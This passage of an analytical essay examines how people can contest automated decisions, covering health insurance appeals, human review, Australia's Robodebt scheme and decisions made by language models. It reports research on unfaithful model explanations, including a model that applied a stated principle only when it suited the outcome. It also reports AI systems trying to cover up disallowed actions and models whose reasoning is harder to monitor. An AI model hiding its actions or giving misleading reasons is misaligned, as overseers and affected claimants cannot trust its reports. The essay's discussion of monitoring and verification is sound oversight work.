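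In the same year, patients appealed 7.5% of refusals and won more than 80% of those appeals. So out of 1,000 refusals, about 130 were wrong, while patients appealed 75 and won roughly 60. Even if every successful appeal overturned one of the 130 wrong refusals, about 70 remained, and only the insurer's own checks could have caught them. The comparison is rough because the sample covers one week and the appeals cover a year, but it suggests that the success rate overstated the error rate about sixfold and that appeals missed at least half of the errors.

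Whether an appeal succeeds also depends heavily on what the insurer refused. According to HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, insurers overturned 36% of the appealed refusals of long-term hospital care, compared with 95% for nursing facilities. A company called naviHealth handled half of the nursing facility requests, and 97% of the appeals against its refusals succeeded. An insurer that loses appeals that often should be able to find out what is going wrong without waiting for more patients to appeal.

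AI tools that draft appeals may raise these rates, but they can't help someone who doesn't know that there is anything to appeal.

### Whether a human reviewer helps

The Dutch regulator published guidance in July 2025 on what makes human intervention in automated decisions meaningful. *Better decision-making with AI* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025) says the human must contribute to the decision, not just play a symbolic part, and that time pressure or an unclear system can hinder this. *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (Digital Government, 2025) adds that the questions for organisations cover people, technology, design, process and governance.

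The guidance covers reviewers who are involved before a decision is final and whose work can take the decision outside Article 22. The Belastingdienst, the Dutch tax authority, acknowledged in a policy response that the regulator had raised concerns about the tax authority's case-selection software. Human intervention after the selection was not always meaningful, or the tax authority could not show that it was.

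Edwards and Veale doubt that even a diligent reviewer would help much when a model weighs many factors, because people find it hard to weigh so many at once. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green surveys 41 policies requiring human oversight. He argues that people generally cannot do the job these policies give them, and that the promise of a human check makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty systems. He wants agencies to produce evidence that the oversight works before they use an algorithm.

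Call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a risk score to help decide which reports of child neglect and abuse to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made the software show some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that the workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

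The call workers had spoken to the person making the report, so they had information that the software lacked. As far as the Amsterdam court could tell, Uber's risk team had not talked to the drivers. A reviewer who has only the software's score and the file it used has little basis for disagreeing with the score. New information is also the best explanation for why so many insurance appeals succeed, since patients and doctors often send some in. If so, the borrower with the stranger's debt should be able to show the reviewer the phone company's letter before any decision is made.

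Human reviewers also make mistakes. In the inspector general's 2019 sample, 18% of refusals to pay for treatment were wrong. Most of these wrong refusals resulted from employee mistakes, such as overlooking a document, or from software that was not programmed or updated correctly.

### Robodebt

For four years, neither individuals nor institutions stopped Australia's Robodebt scheme. From 2015 to 2019, the government used software to look for people who had been overpaid benefits. The software took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over a period and compared the result with the income they had reported each fortnight.

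Suppose a warehouse worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses the job, and claims benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. The tax record shows A$26,000 for the year. Averaged over 26 fortnights, that is A$1,000 each, so the worker appears to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of fortnightly income above A$100, the government demands A$450 for each of those 13 fortnights, a total of A$5,850 that the worker does not owe.

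The mistake in this example is the averaging rule, while the tax record and the arithmetic are correct. The law based benefits on what people actually earned in each fortnight. Averaging gives the correct answer for someone with a steady wage but can be badly wrong for anyone with irregular work, which is common among people who claim benefits.

The scheme also shifted the burden of proof onto individuals. Government staff used to examine the file and use their legal powers to get information from employers, according to extracts from the later inquiry published by Self-Employed Australia. Under Robodebt, people received an income figure for a period that might not match the time they had worked, and had to disprove it. If they didn't, the software automatically raised a debt, potentially with a 10% penalty. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic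 injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes people searching for payslips and bank statements from years earlier, which the department had the power to demand itself. barnoldlaw (2022), a legal blog, reproduces a casual worker's evidence to a parliamentary committee that the benefits agency had advised them to guess their earnings and later sent them a large debt, and that payslips made no difference.

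According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it.

Some people did contest their debts, and most won. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that a tribunal was not satisfied with debts based on averaging in 431 cases and accepted averaging in 114. Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled in March 2017 that the method was unlawful, and did so four more times that year. The hearings were private and the decisions were not published. The department could have appealed, which would have made the cases public, but it did not, and it kept using averaging for everyone else.

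The 545 cases amount to about one for every 800 people with a debt. The tribunal rejected averaging in 79% of them, although the government later admitted that it had no proper legal basis for any debt based only on averaging. Here the success rate was lower than the error rate, the reverse of what the health insurance sample suggests. (Some people did turn out to owe money once officials recalculated their debts properly.)

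Robodebt is a strong example for critics of individual rights, because people had a right to appeal, used it and won, yet the scheme went on for more than two years after Carney's first ruling. But the institutions that are supposed to do better failed too. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by the financial regulator APRA, quotes the inquiry's finding that the Ombudsman, the information commissioner and the tribunal did not hinder the scheme. One reason is that regulators depend on what an organisation tells them. In March 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission reported that two of six people the inquiry had referred to it had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one of them by misleading the Ombudsman (*NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals*, 2026).

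A lawsuit that the government could not keep private ended the scheme. Deanna Amato, with help from a legal aid service, challenged her debt in the Federal Court. In November 2019 the government stopped raising debts based solely on averaging and agreed to a court order stating that averaged income was not enough to establish a debt. Katherine Prygodicz and others then won about A$112 million in a class action settled in 2021. The royal commission, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, uncovered thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had not seen, and in June 2026 the court approved a further A$475 million in compensation. Garbutt-Young's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* reports that about 125,000 registered claimants will share it. That is fewer than a third of the people from whom the government had unlawfully claimed money. Some of the others may not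 qualify, but even the compensation depended on people coming forward to register.

Unlike Carney's rulings, Amato's case was public and led the government to change its treatment of everyone. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the tribunal's successor publish decisions on social security that raise important legal points, and that the department bring them to the attention of its senior officials. It also recommended that the government consider the public value of legal aid when it sets the budget, publish the rules behind automated decisions so that independent experts can examine them, and consider creating a body to audit such decisions.

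A stricter rule would require an agency that loses on a point of law either to appeal or to apply the ruling to everyone in the same position. It would have forced the government to defend averaging in public in 2017 or abandon it, and one person's appeal would have protected hundreds of thousands of people who never appealed. The same rule could apply to a lender whose software miscalculates the debt ratio. It would help less with the stranger's missed payment, because that error affects one file, though a lender that finds one false match could check whether the same bureau has made others.

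## Decisions made by more capable AI

Robodebt's error was in one line of arithmetic, which a lawyer could read and a judge could reject. A language model, the kind of AI that reads and writes text, can write a decision based on a claimant's letters, diaries and payslips together, but nobody can point to the rule it followed.

Public bodies have started to use AI to help review individual cases. In 2024 Nevada's unemployment agency hired Google to build a system that reads transcripts of appeal hearings and drafts a ruling for a human referee to check. Since January 2026 Medicare has run a pilot in six American states in which companies use AI to help review requests for certain treatments. Clinicians make the refusals, but Medicare pays the companies a share of the savings.

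Less visible uses may matter more. The Dutch data protection authority told the 2026 CPDP conference that organisations increasingly have language models built into their workplace software. A caseworker who asks an assistant to summarise a long file lets a model select which facts to highlight, and no register of government algorithms would list this. There seems to be no public count of how often this happens.

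In this section's invented example, a country pays an allowance to anyone who looks after a disabled relative for at least 35 hours a week. A man who cares for his mother sends in 30 pages, including a doctor's letter and a care diary. The agency's language model refuses the claim because he "does not provide enough care".

### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Language models easily produce fluent reasons that fit the case, but an explanation can be plausible, meaning that it sounds reasonable, without being faithful to what drove the output. *From Plausible to Actionable*, a 2026 position paper, argues that a model generates its explanation by the same process as its answer, without any information about how it reached that answer.

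The largest recent test is more encouraging. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They gave 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, short descriptions and asked questions with two possible answers, such as whether an employee would soon leave or a patient had heart disease. Each model gave an answer and an explanation. Five other models then predicted its answer to a slightly different case, first without the explanation and then with it. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

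gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictions are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the explanation has removed 9 of the 30 points of error, a gain of 30%. Over 7,000 pairs of cases, the gain was between 11% and 37%, depending on the model. A model's own explanations also helped more than those a different model wrote for the same answer, even when that model was stronger. This suggests that models have some access to their own criteria, which counts against the position paper.

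Even for the best model, though, about two-thirds of the wrong predictions remained. The explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer in roughly 7% of cases for the leading models and up to 15% for the smallest. In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car drive straight on and kill four men, and swerving into four women. It chose to drive straight on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men.

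Mayne and colleagues did not find that models generally hide prejudice in this way. On a question about income, explanations misled more often when the two people differed in education or occupation, while differences in sex, race or age had almost no effect. The models mostly seemed to have trouble explaining how much a relevant fact had counted. That is still a problem for a claimant who needs to know which fact to dispute. The descriptions were only a few lines long, so the results may not hold for 30 pages of documents.

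Models can also try to give counterfactual explanations of their own decisions. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models could edit a text to change their own answer about it. The share of edits that worked was 12 percentage points higher for each doubling in model size. That trend must flatten, because four doublings would take a model from 50% to 98%. Mayne and colleagues also found that explanations improved with size among open models, but saw no clear trend among commercial ones.

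An edit of this kind has a great advantage over an ordinary reason, because anyone who can run the model can test it. If the explanation from the agency's model is that a diary showing 35 hours would have been enough, an official can change the diary to match, rerun the case and see whether the decision changes.

Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested the reasons small open models gave for rejecting candidates. The models answered questions by choosing among candidates with short profiles, then named something that a rejected candidate's profile lacked. One model ruled out a film because its profile did not mention the director's death. Rastogi asked again after adding a sentence that stated the missing fact, and separately after adding an irrelevant sentence of about the same length. In the film's case, only the missing fact changed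 the choice.

In one set of 387 questions, when only one of the two sentences changed the choice, it was about 3.6 times as likely to be the missing fact as the irrelevant sentence. The difference was not statistically significant when Rastogi tried other models, or six candidates instead of four. So the stated reasons were some guide to what would change the choice, but not a reliable one.

About 32% of the specific complaints were that a profile lacked something it actually contained. In the carer's case, this would be a refusal for lack of a doctor's letter that is on page 2 of the file. Larger models probably make this mistake less often, but a claimant can catch it without knowing anything about models.

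The agency also has to save the reasons the model wrote when it made the decision. *From Plausible to Actionable* points out that the same input can produce different answers and different explanations, and that asking for an explanation may influence the decision. If a carer complains in June about a refusal in March, and an official then asks the model why it refused, the reply is a new text about the file, not a record of the March decision. The Court of Justice requires organisations to describe the procedure they actually applied, and an agency that relies on the June text would struggle to show that it had done so.

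### Running the case again

The lender in the loan example can recompute the score and get 41 every time, but a language model given the same file may refuse the carer on Monday and accept him on Tuesday.

A model can give different answers to the same input, partly by design. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the software usually picks each token at random from the more likely ones. The agency can turn this off and always take the most likely token, but the answers can still vary because of rounding. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, explains that results change with the software routine, the number of requests the processor handles together and the order in which it adds numbers.

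Computers round the results of sums, so the order of addition can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008 and rounds this to 1,010. Real processors keep more digits, but a model does billions of such sums, and when two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference decides between them. Every later token then depends on that choice. Because server load can change the order of the sums, it can also change a borderline claimant's result.

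This makes a single rerun poor evidence. If the model refuses the carer's file 70% of the time, one rerun will probably confirm the refusal. The chance that ten reruns would all refuse is only about 3%, so they would very likely show that the model's decision varies. An agency that finds such a split ought to send the case to a person. Similarly, lenders could report how many equally good models would have accepted an applicant.

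To reproduce a particular decision, the agency has to keep:

- the exact version of the model and the precision of its numbers
- the full instructions it received, including any the supplier added
- every document, in the order in which the model received it, and the result of every database search
- the settings and random numbers that determined the choice of tokens
- the complete output, including any reasoning before the answer

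Many agencies could not compile this list because they rent the model from another company. Song (2026) notes in *FlashProve-Next* that clients of closed models cannot verify which model the supplier ran, its precision, its hidden instructions or how much reasoning it used. The supplier may also withdraw the model before an appeal is heard. An agency that wants its decisions to be checkable therefore has to write record-keeping and access to old versions into the contract.

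Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that AI systems have at times tried to cover up disallowed actions. Separate software should therefore log the steps an AI agent takes, such as searching databases or emailing an employer.

A regulator with a copy of the model can check a logged decision without getting exactly the same numbers. *TOPLOC* condenses the model's internal values into a short fingerprint, which the regulator compares with its own run, allowing for differences between processors. In the researchers' tests, it caught every change to the model, the prompt or the precision and raised no false alarms. According to MATS, a research training programme, a related method called Activation-DiFR detected a model running at reduced precision almost perfectly from two tokens of output. Either method would expose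 a supplier that used a cheaper version for some claimants, but only to someone with access to the real model.

### What a proof costs now

A cryptographic proof would give the carer the same assurance without giving anyone a copy of the model. Until recently, such proofs were too slow to be practical. Pal, Zahran and colleagues wrote in February 2026, in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, that zero-knowledge checks were thousands of times slower than running the model. In November Anthropic released FlashProve, whose proofs take 70 to 95 times as long as running the model, according to Pogorelec (2026). Solberg's Sable, released the same month, takes 41 to 50 times as long.

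| System | Model | What it proves | Time to prove | Hides the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 7 billion parameters | One run of the model | 388 seconds | Yes |
| FlashProve (2026) | 400 billion parameters, about 16 billion in use per token | One token after a 1,024-token prompt | 59 seconds | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | 32 billion parameters | 4,096 tokens | 93 seconds | No |
| Sable (2026) | 32 billion parameters | 16,384 tokens | 398 seconds | No |

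The zkLLM time comes from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), and the FlashProve time comes from *Maverick* (2026). The systems in the table prove different things, so the table shows the trend better than it ranks them. Per parameter and token, Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM.

Solberg puts the cost of the 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents. The carer's 30 pages might come to 16,000 tokens, and at the same hourly price that proof would cost about 28 cents. The agency would need to prove only the refusals that people dispute. An agent that made 50 calls to the model, each of 4,096 tokens, would need 50 proofs. These would take 77 minutes and cost $3.20, far less than an hour of a lawyer's time.

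For long files, proving time grows faster than file length, because a language model relates each token to all the earlier ones. The effect is small for short inputs. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) found that going from 4 to 32 tokens multiplied the proving time for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, by only about 1.8. With Sable, going from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens multiplies proving time by 4.3.

Neither new system fully meets the carer's needs. Sable proves the whole reply, including the random choices, which follow from a number that the server does not choose. The agency therefore can't run the case repeatedly until it gets a refusal. But each proof is about 140 MB, and someone could reconstruct the model from about 19,000 of them. Solberg intends Sable for auditors and for models that are already public. FlashProve hides the model, but it doesn't check random choices, and by default it checks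 only one token. According to Solberg, it would also accept a reply that someone had cut short. If the model wrote "Refuse, unless the night care on page 9 counts", the agency could send the carer only the word "Refuse", with a proof that FlashProve would accept.

As with boosted trees, both systems work with a rounded version of the model in their proofs. The agency would have to use that version for its real decisions. Solberg's rounded version scored 81.8% on a general knowledge test, compared with 83.2% for the original.

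Song proposes a proof that works with the model as companies normally run it and covers random choices. It would also keep the supplier's weights, its instructions to the model and the model's reasoning secret. Hiding the weights is reasonable, but a public agency deciding a claim should publish its instructions, as Spain's Supreme Court required for BOSCO's code, because they can determine how the claim is judged. An instruction to ignore care at night, for example, would be a rule applied to the carer's claim. The agency should also prove that the model received the published instructions and no others.

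Some checks take less computation, but they offer a narrower guarantee or require a public model. With *Maverick*, the supplier does no extra work and the client's own computer checks the calculation, using at most 7 GB of memory in the tests. The client needs access to parts of the model, so the method suits open models. Checking a proof from the lightweight protocol behind the zkLLM comparison takes 12 milliseconds, but each proof reveals some of the model's weights.

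Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes proofs that a response came from a committed model. As with the loan, such a proof would be valid even if the model had misread the diary. Peng and colleagues describe a use that might help claimants more, in which an organisation proves how its model performed on a declared set of test cases. If a tribunal chose 1,000 past claims and kept its own rulings secret until the model had answered, the agency could prove the model's error rate without disclosing the model.

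### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers study how a model gets from its input to its output. If they could identify the cause of a refusal, the carer would not have to rely on the model's own account. On 3 December 2026 Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding models' mechanisms, towards work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Full understanding has proved difficult, while tools that translate a model's internal activity into text have worked better. Anthropic uses monitors based on these tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier.

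Researchers often check a model by reading the reasoning it writes before its answer. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Mayne and colleagues tested models from before these releases, so their gains of 11% to 37% may not apply to newer models.

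One available tool, the Jacobian lens, lists concepts that a model represents in its middle layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present an improved version with a public demonstration on an open 27-billion-parameter model. They ask readers to treat the results as preliminary. If the agency used an open model, an expert could load the carer's file and see whether the lens lists a concept such as "fraud" while the model reads his surname. If the model were closed, only the supplier could run this check.

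Such a finding would be a lead, not proof, because a concept can be present in the model without affecting its answer. The expert could instead test the model from the outside by changing the surname, leaving the other 30 pages alone, and running both files enough times to rule out chance. For someone who wants to overturn a decision, this test gives stronger evidence than interpretability tools currently can.

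### Checking the decision instead of the process

People contest caseworkers' decisions by disputing the stated grounds. An agency can make this possible with a language model too, by requiring every refusal to include the quoted rule, quoted facts with page numbers, and any calculation. A person, a court or another program can then test each part, whether or not the stated grounds reflect what happened inside the model.

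Instead of "does not provide enough care", the carer would receive this:

> Section 4 of the Carers Act requires at least 35 hours of care a week. Your care diary (page 3) records "4 hours a day, every day". 7 × 4 = 28 hours, which is less than 35. We have therefore refused your claim.

| Question | Who can answer it | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does section 4 require 35 hours? | Anyone with the Act | Yes |
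| Does page 3 contain the quoted words? | A simple program | Yes |
| Is 7 × 4 less than 35? | A simple program | Yes |
| Does the file show any other care? | The carer, or someone who reads all 30 pages | Yes, 1.5 hours every night (page 9) |

The night care adds 10.5 hours a week, which brings the total to 38.5, so the agency should have paid. The carer can show this in two sentences. He doesn't need to know why the model overlooked page 9, because under section 4 no reason for overlooking it could justify the refusal.

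A wrong decision passed the first three checks. Checking quotations catches invented facts and false complaints like the ones Rastogi counted, and a program can do it for every refusal before it goes out, but it doesn't catch omissions. The agency could reduce these by requiring the model to list every passage about hours of care, and by having a second model search the file for evidence in the claimant's favour. If each model missed page 9 in 5% of such cases, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss it in 0.25%. Two models that learned from similar text probably make some of the same mistakes, so the real figure would be higher, up to 5% if their mistakes were always the same.

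A model can also come up with a new ground whenever the old one fails, as officials did to Bismillah Bee. The agency can easily ask for another reason, and a 30-page file nearly always contains something to object to. The agency should have to state all its grounds in the first letter and lose the right to add others later, unless the claimant's circumstances change.

Some rules don't give a clear answer. If the legal test is whether care is "substantial", a model can accurately cite 28 hours of care in support of either decision. The cited facts don't settle the question, so it matters what drove the model's decision. In these cases, a human should decide after hearing from the claimant.

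Checkable reasons protect people least when the agency is biased in which cases it refuses. Suppose 400 people submit a diary with one week missing, 200 from each of two districts. The rules require a complete diary, but the agency often overlooks a small gap. The model refuses 120 people from the first district and 40 from the second. All 160 letters quote the correct rule and point to a real gap, so they all pass every check. The unfairness is that the model overlooked the gap for 160 people in the second district but only 80 in the first, and nobody who was accepted complains. Similarly, GPT-5.2's principle about active measures was sound, but the model applied it only when it suited the outcome.

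To find out whether the district affects a model's decisions, someone has to compare acceptances as well as refusals, or change the district in the same file and run it again. An individual can't do either, but a regulator could do both. The regulator would have to run each file several times to separate the effect of the district from the model's ordinary inconsistency.

### AI on the claimant's side

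Claimants can use language models too. The carer could give one his 30 pages and the refusal letter and ask for every mention of care. A driver who receives dozens of data files from Uber could ask for a program that joins them and looks for duplicated ratings. Binns and colleagues had to build their own tool to do this. American services such as Counterforce Health and Claimable draft appeals against health insurers' refusals. The argument that people lack the time and expertise to use their rights is much weaker now than when the only help available was a lawyer.

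There are few good measurements of how much free drafting tools help people appeal, and the success rate of appeals is a misleading one. A service whose users won 80% of their appeals would only be matching the ordinary rate for Medicare Advantage. A more useful figure is the number of refusals overturned out of every 1,000, which was 93 in 2024, from 115 appeals. If free drafting tools doubled the appeals to 230 and the success rate fell to 60% because people with weaker cases also appealed, patients would win 138, which is 45 more than before. A trial could measure the effect by offering help to a random half of the people who receive a refusal.

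Assistants also make mistakes. If an assistant wrongly says in an appeal that a document is missing, the mistake wastes the claimant's one chance with a reviewer. An appeal should therefore cite page numbers, as the refusal does.

Deployers will respond to a rise in appeals. For Medicare Advantage insurers, each 10-percentage-point increase in the appeal rate would mean about 410,000 more appeals a year. Insurers could hire reviewers, correct the kinds of refusals that are repeatedly overturned, or use models to answer the appeals. If they use models, an appeal may become an exchange between the patient's program and the insurer's, and a patient whose problem neither program can handle will need a right to reach a person even more than before.

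Deployers could also use AI in ways that claimants can't match. An insurer has years of records on who appealed and who gave up. It could train a model on them to predict who will appeal, then apply the rules more strictly to people who probably won't. There seems to be no public evidence that any insurer does this, but it would be hard to detect because each refusal could cite a valid reason.

Whether more capable AI helps individuals or deployers more depends largely on what deployers have to disclose. A more capable assistant makes every right to data more valuable because it can help with the reading, arithmetic and writing that individuals have most lacked help with. But it can't supply facts the deployer withholds. The carer's assistant could find the night care on page 9 in seconds because the carer has the diary. A driver's assistant, however capable, could not work out from one £9.40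 offer which of Uber's undisclosed factors had lowered it.
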